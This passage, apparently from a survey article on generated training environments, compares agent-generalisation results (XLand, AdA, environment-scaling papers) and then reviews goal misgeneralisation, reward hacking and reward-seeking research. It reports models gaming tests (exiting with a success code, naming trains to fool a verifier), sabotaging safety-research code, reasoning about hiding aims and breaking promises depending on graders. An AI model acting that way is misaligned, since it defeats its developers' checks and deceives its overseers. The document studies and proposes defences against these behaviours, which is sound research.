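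Neither A nor B is better by this rule, because B scores higher at the 0th and 25th percentiles and A scores higher at the median. Someone who needs an agent that rarely fails outright would choose B, and someone who cares about typical performance might choose A. A third agent with 30%, 40% and 60% at those three percentiles would be better than both.

The percentages depend on how good the reference agents are, and the percentiles also depend on which games the designers put in the test. Two agents with identical percentiles may fail at completely different games.

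### XLand's tests in 2021

The 11,746 tasks in DeepMind's larger test set came from the same kind of generator as the training tasks, so the terrain pieces, objects and goal language were familiar. However, five of the seven co-players were trained agents that the learner had never encountered. The final agent earned some reward on 95% of the tasks, and the rest were impossible. It scored 82% at the 10th percentile and 112% at the median.

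The score of 112% means that the agent beat the reference agents on a typical game, but it doesn't show that the agent played almost perfectly. Some of the reference agents had trained only on simpler games. The final agent's normalised scores were highest on very competitive games and on goals with many conditions, perhaps partly because the reference agents were weak at these.

DeepMind's staff also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. Many of these were outside the training distribution, meaning the generator would produce them very rarely or never. The agent's average return on them was 585 out of a possible 900, or at least 65% of the best achievable return.

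In the best-known example, the agent had to reach a purple pyramid on a higher floor in a world with no ramp. The training generator never made such worlds. The agent searched for a way up and began throwing objects around. After about five seconds, a slab landed with one end on the upper floor. The agent froze it in place with its gadget and walked up it to the pyramid. Stooke and colleagues caution that the agent may have been looking for a ramp under the objects, or may just move things around when it doesn't know what to do.

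The agent failed tasks that required several ramps, which suggests that it had no general understanding of them. When a chasm separated it from its target, it fell in and couldn't get out, probably because no training world had a place it couldn't escape from. In another task, the co-player followed the agent everywhere, and the agent only had to lead it to a particular floor but never did.

The agent coped better with a change of goal. On 500 simple tasks with an inactive co-player, DeepMind switched the goal partway through an episode, which had never happened in training. The agent then did almost as well as if it had started with the new goal.

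DeepMind used some of the hand-written tasks to measure the value of 100 million steps of extra training. As a share of the 900-point maximum, the average scores were:

- 9% for an agent that had only those 100 million steps;
- 39% for the XLand agent without extra training;
- 77% for the XLand agent after extra training.

With this practice, the agent learned to lead the co-player to an easier version of its target floor. The comparison is fair for someone who already has the trained agent, but total compute isn't equal, because the XLand agent had already trained for billions of steps. The paper also reports an average improvement of 340%, even though the average score doubled, because tasks with a starting score near zero can produce very large percentage gains.

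### AdA's tests in 2023

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* tested whether AdA could learn a new task within a few trials. AdA's score improved with more trials on over 80% of the 1,000 test tasks, which came from the training distribution but used new games and terrain. The largest gain came between one trial and two, and AdA kept improving up to 13 trials, although it had never had more than six in training.

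The researchers also wrote 30 single-player tasks by hand and recruited 100 people to play them. The players first practised the controls on 23 other tasks. Both AdA and the players improved with repeated trials, and AdA improved at least as quickly as the players did. The rates of improvement are more trustworthy than the scores, because the players reported that the game lagged.

People could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't. In one, called Spacer Tool, the player has to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it. The solution is to push them with a third object, which XLand's tasks hardly ever require. AdA failed even after a person demonstrated the solution, so the problem wasn't just a lack of time to explore. AdA also solved an assembly task on top of a plateau that the human players couldn't, probably because the task required precise control.

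In the same paper, agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks scored higher on the generated test tasks than agents trained on a pool of 200 million, especially at the 20th percentile and for the larger of two network sizes. Each agent trained for 25 billion steps, with the same task filter and the same teacher.

Each agent trained on only a small fraction of the tasks in either pool. AdA made 30 attempts at each task that passed the filter, and each attempt took at least 75 steps, so 25 billion steps were enough for at most about 11 million tasks. The larger pool mainly made worlds and games repeat less often, because it combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games instead of 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games. The experiment is good evidence that such variety helps inside XLand, but it doesn't separate the effect of more worlds from that of more games, and it didn't test agents outside XLand.

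### More environments for language models

Builders can give an agent more attempts at a task, more tasks under the same rules, or more sets of rules. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes these three options and argues that general agents need the third. Recent experiments with language models mostly support this claim for new tasks similar to the training tasks, but there is less evidence for unrelated tasks.

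*RLVE* (2025) trained four models on increasingly large collections of reasoning environments, keeping the set-up otherwise identical. All four did better on 50 held-out environments as the collection grew. A single environment can generate unlimited tasks, so a shortage of data can't explain the benefit of adding environments. However, the held-out environments came from the same project, so they tested the models on new puzzles more than on a new kind of work.

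Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, found that adding environments can also be useless or harmful. They collected 200 visual puzzles and games and set 30 aside for testing. They then compared training on all 170 remaining environments with training on two subsets of 30, using 7,680 samples in every run. One subset was random, and the other was chosen to cover many abilities while avoiding environments that duplicated or interfered with one another. Two environments interfere when weight changes that improve performance on one tend to worsen it on the other.

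These are the results for a model with 4 billion parameters. The last column is its average score on three general tests of reasoning about images.

| Training environments | Held-out environments, single-step | Held-out environments, multi-step | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 | 60.3 |
| All 170 | 17.6 | 8.3 | 60.4 |
| 30 at random | 17.9 | 7.1 | 60.4 |
| 30 selected | 21.0 | 12.2 | 61.1 |

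Training on the selected 30 environments led to better scores on the held-out environments than training on all 170, and the same was true for a model twice the size. When Zhu and colleagues stopped checking for interference, the multi-step score dropped to 6.8, below the untrained model's score.

The gains also shrink as tasks become less like those used in training. The model's single-step score rose by 24.6 points on new examples of the 30 selected environments, by 7.2 points on held-out environments, and by less than 1 point on the general tests.

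This doesn't prove that 170 environments are too many. The total number of training samples was fixed, so each of the 170 got about 45, compared with 256 for each of the 30, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some may have needed more training. Interference may also be mostly a problem for agents that work from images. When the researchers converted the same environments to text, a model trained on a mixture of them performed only 1.3% worse than separately trained models, compared with 10.7% worse for the visual versions.

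Some evidence suggests that skills transfer between subjects. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training on 20,000 synthetic ones spread over four types of coding task. The model trained on the synthetic problems did better on mathematics tests, despite having less data. But the two sets differed in who or what wrote the problems as well as in variety, so variety may not explain all of the difference.

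Another way to add variety is to combine environments, for example by having one task involve both a calendar and a bank. *CompoWorld* (2026) trained one model to imitate 1,000 recorded attempts from single environments and another to imitate 1,000 from combined environments, using the same number of environments for each. The model trained on combined environments scored 17.5 on a banking benchmark, against 9.6 for the other model, and 33.3 against 12.8 on an automation benchmark. On two benchmarks, training on single environments left the model slightly worse than before. Attempts that span several environments are probably longer, though, so training on them may have used more compute.

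*CrossEnv* (2026) reports that models also improved on new combinations of familiar environments. After practising on workflows of up to 14 tool calls, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models got better at workflows of 24 to 28 calls, but a smaller model got worse at these longer workflows late in training. Gains on outside benchmarks were not consistently larger for tasks that resembled the training tasks, which suggests that the models learned more than the training format.

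*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) found less transfer. The researchers trained one copy of a model on command-line tasks and another on software bugs, and each did better than the other on its own kind of test. The copies also differed in what the paper calls environmental curiosity, roughly an agent's readiness to use things it comes across, and this habit didn't carry over between the two kinds of work. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, a copy trained on AppWorld solved 44.2% of tasks on the first attempt, while the copy trained on command-line tasks solved 34.5%. The command-line copy did better when both could make many attempts, so training on AppWorld seems to have narrowed the range of approaches the model tried.

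SPADE helped most on puzzles that resembled its own games. A builder who knows what the agent will be used for should therefore include similar tasks in its training, along with any others.

Studies of how the number of training environments affects performance also need careful interpretation. *EnvFactory* (2026) trained models with 50, 75 and 85 environments and found a smaller gain from the second increase than from the first. But the second increase added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first, so the gain per environment may not have fallen.

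### A reviewer's checklist

Someone reviewing a claim that generated environments taught general skills could ask for five things.

1. **Distance from training.** *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends holding out whole environments as well as individual tasks. Results should appear separately for new tasks in familiar environments, for new environments, and for unrelated work. It also helps to remove the training tasks closest to the test and train again. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) does this with simple arithmetic. To test how well a model learns to find the number before a given one, some versions train without the task of finding the number after it.

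2. **Overlap with the generator's source material.** A task can be missing from the training set and still have shaped it. The generator may have started from the benchmark's own examples, or from documents about the same websites. Selection can leak information too. Zhu and colleagues drew up their list of abilities from all 200 environments, including the 30 test ones, which may have tilted their choice slightly towards the test. The developers should list the generator's sources and search them for test material.

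3. **Baselines with equal compute.** The total should include the cost of writing tasks, filtering them and making any attempts that the learner doesn't train on. The baselines should include the untrained model and a good fixed set of tasks. Doubling the number of tasks on a fixed budget also halves the practice on each one. The arithmetic study therefore trains one 16-task model for twice as long, so that it gets as much practice per task as the 8-task model. A reviewer would ideally see both comparisons.

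4. **Worst cases.** A low percentile and the share of tasks with no reward should appear beside the average. People should attempt the failed tasks, to separate hard ones from impossible ones. Repeated attempts matter as well. AdA's score on a single task could vary between attempts with a standard deviation of 0.43, on a scale where 1 is roughly the best possible score. DeepMind averaged 50 attempts per task, which brought this down to at most 0.06.

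5. **Tests by people who did not build the generator.** Builders may unconsciously write tests that suit their agents, or supply exactly the information needed. *WorkWorlds* (2026) measured a related effect by running the same eight office tasks in a company built beforehand and in environments that experts had assembled for those tasks. The agents passed 68.0% of the time in the first case and 76.7% in the second, mainly because they found the relevant evidence more often. Switching from one expert's environment to another's changed the pass rate by 6.6 points. Such a difference is as large as many of the gains that developers report from training, so a result should hold up with more than one test builder.

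## Finding out what goals the agent has learned

A high score on held-out tasks shows that an agent can earn reward in new places, but not what it is aiming at, because two different aims can produce the same behaviour on every task in the test. If the cheese in a maze is always in the top right corner, an agent that looks for cheese and an agent that heads for the corner get the same score, and a tester can tell them apart only by putting the cheese somewhere else.

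### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experimental demonstrations of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. This can be worse than plain incompetence, because a skilled agent can get much further in pursuing the wrong goal.

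Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, the platform game from Procgen. The agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

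*CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, repeats the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. With the coin in random places, the agent got it in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent picked up 55.50% of the coins, since many of them lie on the way. The 3.63-point difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive, because it didn't seek out the coin and carried on to the right after passing it.

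The agent could have learned to run to the right or to run to the wall at the end, and either would explain this behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through it every time. But the agent's *critic*, a second network that predicts future reward during training, predicted the most reward just before the wall, where the coin used to be. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to those predictions. The two networks had learned different substitutes for the coin, and someone who inspected only the critic would have predicted the agent's behaviour wrongly.

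The paper also offers a formal test that compares two explanations of an agent's path τ. The path has probability p_agt(τ) if the agent was pursuing some goal, and p_dev(τ) if it was following an arbitrary rule. If the reward is low and p_agt(τ) is usually larger than p_dev(τ), the agent is pursuing a goal other than the intended one. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour to an agent that walked to the goal's old location, and 7% to one that got stuck. The test requires a list of every goal the agent might have, which is just a list of squares in a grid world but which nobody could write for an office assistant.

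### Whether more variety cures it

The coin experiment already had plenty of variety. Procgen's designers built its games to make agents generalise. The levels differed in terrain and enemies, but not in the coin's position.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent ignored it far less often, and more randomisation reduced this further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere.

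The problem was harder to correct in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese always in the top right corner, then with it somewhere in a region around that corner, which they enlarged in stages. The agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer reliably there.

A substitute goal doesn't have to match the real one perfectly. In another maze game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

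Sometimes the training tasks are consistent with more than one goal. One agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line, but its training didn't determine whether colour or shape mattered. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

XLand is the best example of variety that should help an agent learn the intended goal. Its generator changes the goal as well as the terrain, so no colour or location stays valuable for long, and the agent has to use the goal it receives. When DeepMind switched the goal partway through an episode, the agent did almost as well as with a fixed goal, which suggests that it was using the goal it received.

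A language model that writes environments may not provide this kind of variety. Suppose it writes 1,000 online shops, and in nearly all of them the product the user wants is the first search result. Even if the shops sell very different things, an agent can learn to click the first result, and counting the environments would not reveal the problem.

### Minimax regret as a remedy

If rare levels teach the agent the right goal, a generator could look for them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied whether training on high-regret levels does this. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly on the right one.

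Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in one maze out of 1,000. An agent that always runs to the corner has an average return at most 0.001 below the best possible. Real training never reaches the best average exactly, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best, it may produce this agent. More generally, let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and ε the distance from the best average at which training stops. The researchers prove that if α ≤ ε, training on the average return can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal after release.

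Regret works differently because rarity doesn't dilute it. The corner-running agent can have a regret close to 1 in a maze with the cheese elsewhere, so a generator that maximises regret would build such mazes until the agent learned to look for cheese. An agent within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any mix of levels the generator can build. (If the agent can't see the whole level, the bound also has to include regret that no policy can avoid, as in the T-maze.)

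In the experiments, a mouse moved through three kinds of generated maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and compared random levels with prioritised level replay and ACCEL, which edits levels.

| Maze | Wrong goal | Share of distinguishing levels at which random training worked | Training on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the corner | About 10% | Every method worked at 1%, and some at lower shares |
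| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the dish | About 1% | Worked at lower shares than random training |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | About 10% | Worked at lower shares with exact regret; ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than random training |

Agents trained by ACCEL with exact regret pursued the right goal in all three mazes, even when only 1 training level in 100,000 was distinguishing. But a builder rarely knows the exact regret. The estimate used here is similar to MaxMC and depends on the highest return the agent has ever had on a level. In Keys and Chests, the distinguishing levels have few chests, so an agent seldom gets a high return by luck. The estimate then leaves out most of the regret, and ACCEL's edits produced more of the wrong levels.

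Methods can't replay distinguishing levels that never occur. When there were none, ACCEL still worked if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability, the other popular way to select levels, as a remedy. It may not work, because an agent that always runs to the corner has a success rate p near 0 in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so p(1 − p) is also near 0. A filter that keeps tasks of medium difficulty would discard those mazes as too hard, although they are the ones the agent most needs.

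As with box surfing, regret can't correct a faulty environment. If the code gives reward for reaching the corner, an agent that runs to the corner has zero regret.

### What XLand's probes revealed

An agent can also pursue the stated goal in a way its designers didn't want. The XLand agent that lifted and dropped the ball in Stop Rolling satisfied its goal formula. This is *reward hacking*, earning reward in an unintended way, rather than goal misgeneralisation. Moving the ball or changing its colour wouldn't reveal the problem, because the agent was doing what the formula rewarded.

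Other probes tested how XLand agents treated co-players. The agents cooperated more with copies of themselves as training went on, but dominated weaker versions. Nobody designed either behaviour. Each agent earned reward only for its own goal, so a likely explanation is that an agent benefits from sharing with an equal, who can fight back, but doesn't need to share with a player who can't. A developer who tested the agent only with copies of itself might call it cooperative and be surprised by how it treated a weaker partner.

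Stooke and colleagues also describe habits that the agent applied whatever the co-player was trying to do. It sought out other players to see what they were doing. If one of them was holding an object that mattered to the agent's goal, it tagged that player to remove them briefly. This is sensible against most opponents, but it would be a mistake if the other player was bringing the object over to help. Such behaviour looks more like a collection of rules that usually work than a single goal, so one probe isn't enough to predict what the agent will do in general.

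### When reward hacking spreads

A further risk with language models is that learning to cheat on tests can change how they behave elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's own training where those cheats worked. One cheat was to exit the program with a code that signals success before any test could fail.

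As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious requests and reasoned about hiding its aims. When asked to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

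Three measures helped:

- preventing the cheating in the first place;
- making the safety training more varied, so that it covered more than chats;
- telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, which the researchers call *inoculation prompting*.

The last measure cut the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour comes less from the cheating itself than from what the model learns about itself by breaking a rule. It is a strange remedy to rely on, since the model still doesn't do the programming tasks properly.

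The researchers made cheating likely on purpose, by supplying the tricks and choosing vulnerable environments. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* raises a general difficulty with such experiments. The deliberately misaligned models are supposed to represent dangerous future models, but nobody yet has those models to compare them with, whereas a biologist can compare a laboratory animal with the creature it stands for.

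Models can find loopholes without being told about them, though. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four small games, each with a flaw such as a misleading measure of success or a way to tamper with the reward. Models trained in these games often learned to exploit the flaws without instruction. Generated environments can contain many such flaws, as the audits of faulty verifiers found. It is unclear how much accidental cheating it takes before other behaviour suffers.

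### Whether variety favours seeking reward

Varied tasks remove accidental clues like the coin's position. But every training task has a reward, so a model can do well in all of them by working out what the grader rewards and producing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. In one of its examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data suggests that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons about the grader and answers 4.

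Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model that hacks rewards may have learned to skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering a grader, while a reward-seeker may behave perfectly as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

Reading a model's reasoning is an unreliable way to detect this, since it may act on beliefs it never writes down. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the beliefs. Their method goes like this:

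1. They pick two styles that exclude each other, such as two ways of writing a loop in Python.
2. They train one copy of the model on invented articles and papers which imply that graders reward style A and users prefer style B.
3. They train a second copy on documents that imply the reverse.
4. They give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each uses style A.

The *grader gap* is

(rate of A when graders reward A and users prefer B) − (rate of A when graders reward B and users prefer A).

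If the first copy uses style A 70% of the time and the second uses it 25% of the time, the gap is 45 points in the grader's favour. The documents set the grader against somebody else because, if they mentioned only the grader, the model might assume that users also wanted style A and adopt it for that reason.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training continued. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed close to zero.

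The model's honesty followed the same pattern. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then can't finish the task without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed graders rewarded, while the early version was much less sensitive to this. Such a model might pass an honesty test only because it has guessed that the test is about honesty.

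The measure seems to detect what it should. An open model that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards had a gap of 86 points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. When Højmark and colleagues trained models to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership, each model's largest gap on short Python tasks was for the group it had been trained to please.

However, the o3 experiment shows an effect of more training and doesn't isolate the effect of variety. The argument about variety is mostly theoretical. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model in which reward-seeking starts out rare but becomes dominant if the training is diverse enough. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse the training has to be. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues present a framework for measuring which training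 pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help researchers test qualitative arguments like this one.

Variety could favour reward-seeking because it reduces how much practice a model gets at tricks that work in only one environment. Suppose a model makes 100,000 training attempts, split evenly among its environments. With 10 environments, it practises such a trick in 10,000 attempts, but with 10,000 environments, it does so in only 10. It can practise a habit that works everywhere in all 100,000 attempts in both cases.

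But variety gives the same advantage to another habit that works everywhere, which is reading the instruction and doing what the user wants. If every verifier is right, the two habits earn the same reward, and which one the model learns depends on other things, such as which came more naturally to it before training. On tasks where the verifier is wrong, reward-seeking earns more. The worst combination is therefore a large, varied pool of tasks with careless verifiers, and variety is more plausibly a remedy when the verifiers are accurate.

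*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The study was one person's course project, and Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result. It does suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce measurable reward-seeking.

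### Data that passes screening

Even if builders screen what the generator writes to avoid these problems, some harmful data might still get through. If a generator were told to write training data that would misalign a model, and could practise against the screen, it might find a kind of harmful text that the screen accepts after enough attempts.

An ordinary generator has no such instructions, but if its training rewards it for getting tasks past a filter, it also gets many attempts and may find whatever the filter misses. Many generated environments are games or stories. A trading game that can be won by lying to the other players might look harmless to a reviewer, but it isn't clear when a model will treat the lying as part of the game and when it will carry the habit over to real work.

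Screening can also fail without an attacker. The coding attempts that Rajan examined had all passed their tests before developers trained a model on them, but some were wrong. One wrong fix detected the random numbers used in the tests and returned answers from a prepared table. Another removed security checks from a login service. In a second public training set, model reviewers judged 5.4% of 485 attempts to be wrong fixes. Rajan didn't measure whether such examples change a model's wider behaviour, but they are the kind of cheating that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained on.

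### What a reviewer can do

The most direct way to check which goal an agent has learned is to give it a probe task on which two possible goals require different actions. The reviewer has to think of the rival goal first, and a good way to start is to look for whatever stays constant across the training tasks.

| Intended goal | Possible rival | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Run to the right | Put the coin in the middle, and measure how often an agent that ignores it gets it anyway |
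| Buy the product the user asked for | Click the first result | Put the right product fourth |
| Add a song to the named playlist | Change the newest playlist | Make the named playlist the oldest |
| Admit when a task is impossible | Say what the grader rewards | Change what the model believes about the grader |

A good probe can work without access to the model's internals. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), models had to find a rule that explained why some trains go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name, which satisfied a verifier that checked only the labels. The researchers exposed these lists by renaming the trains and checking the same answer again, since only a real rule still works after the change.

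Models without this kind of reinforcement learning, such as GPT-4o, never took the shortcut, while GPT-5 and Olmo 3 did. GPT-5-mini took it 0, 32 and 84 times at low, medium and high reasoning effort, so a reviewer should test a model at the effort level people will use. Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of one model, one with a weaker verifier and one with a verifier that also renamed the trains. Only the first copy learned the shortcut. These results come from a single kind of logic puzzle. Once a probe becomes part of the reward, the reviewer needs new probes, because training can teach the model to pass the old one.

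Reviewers should also audit the agent on work that differs from both its training tasks and its safety training. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model would have passed an audit that consisted only of chats. If the agent may be a reward-seeker, the audit should include situations where nobody appears to be grading, and others where the apparent grader wants something different from the user. Højmark and colleagues recommend testing versions saved during training as well as the finished model, because a trend is easier to interpret than a single score.

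Finally, developers should keep a record of each task the agent trained on, the version of its verifier, the number of attempts, and the attempts that earned reward. A copy of the generator isn't enough, because filters and replay determine which tasks the agent practises and how often. Developers should also keep earlier versions of the model; vigji could test Olmo 3 only because its developers had published earlier versions. If an agent turns out to click the first search result every time, the developers can then count how many tasks rewarded that, add shops where the right product is further down, and retrain from a version that didn't yet have the habit.
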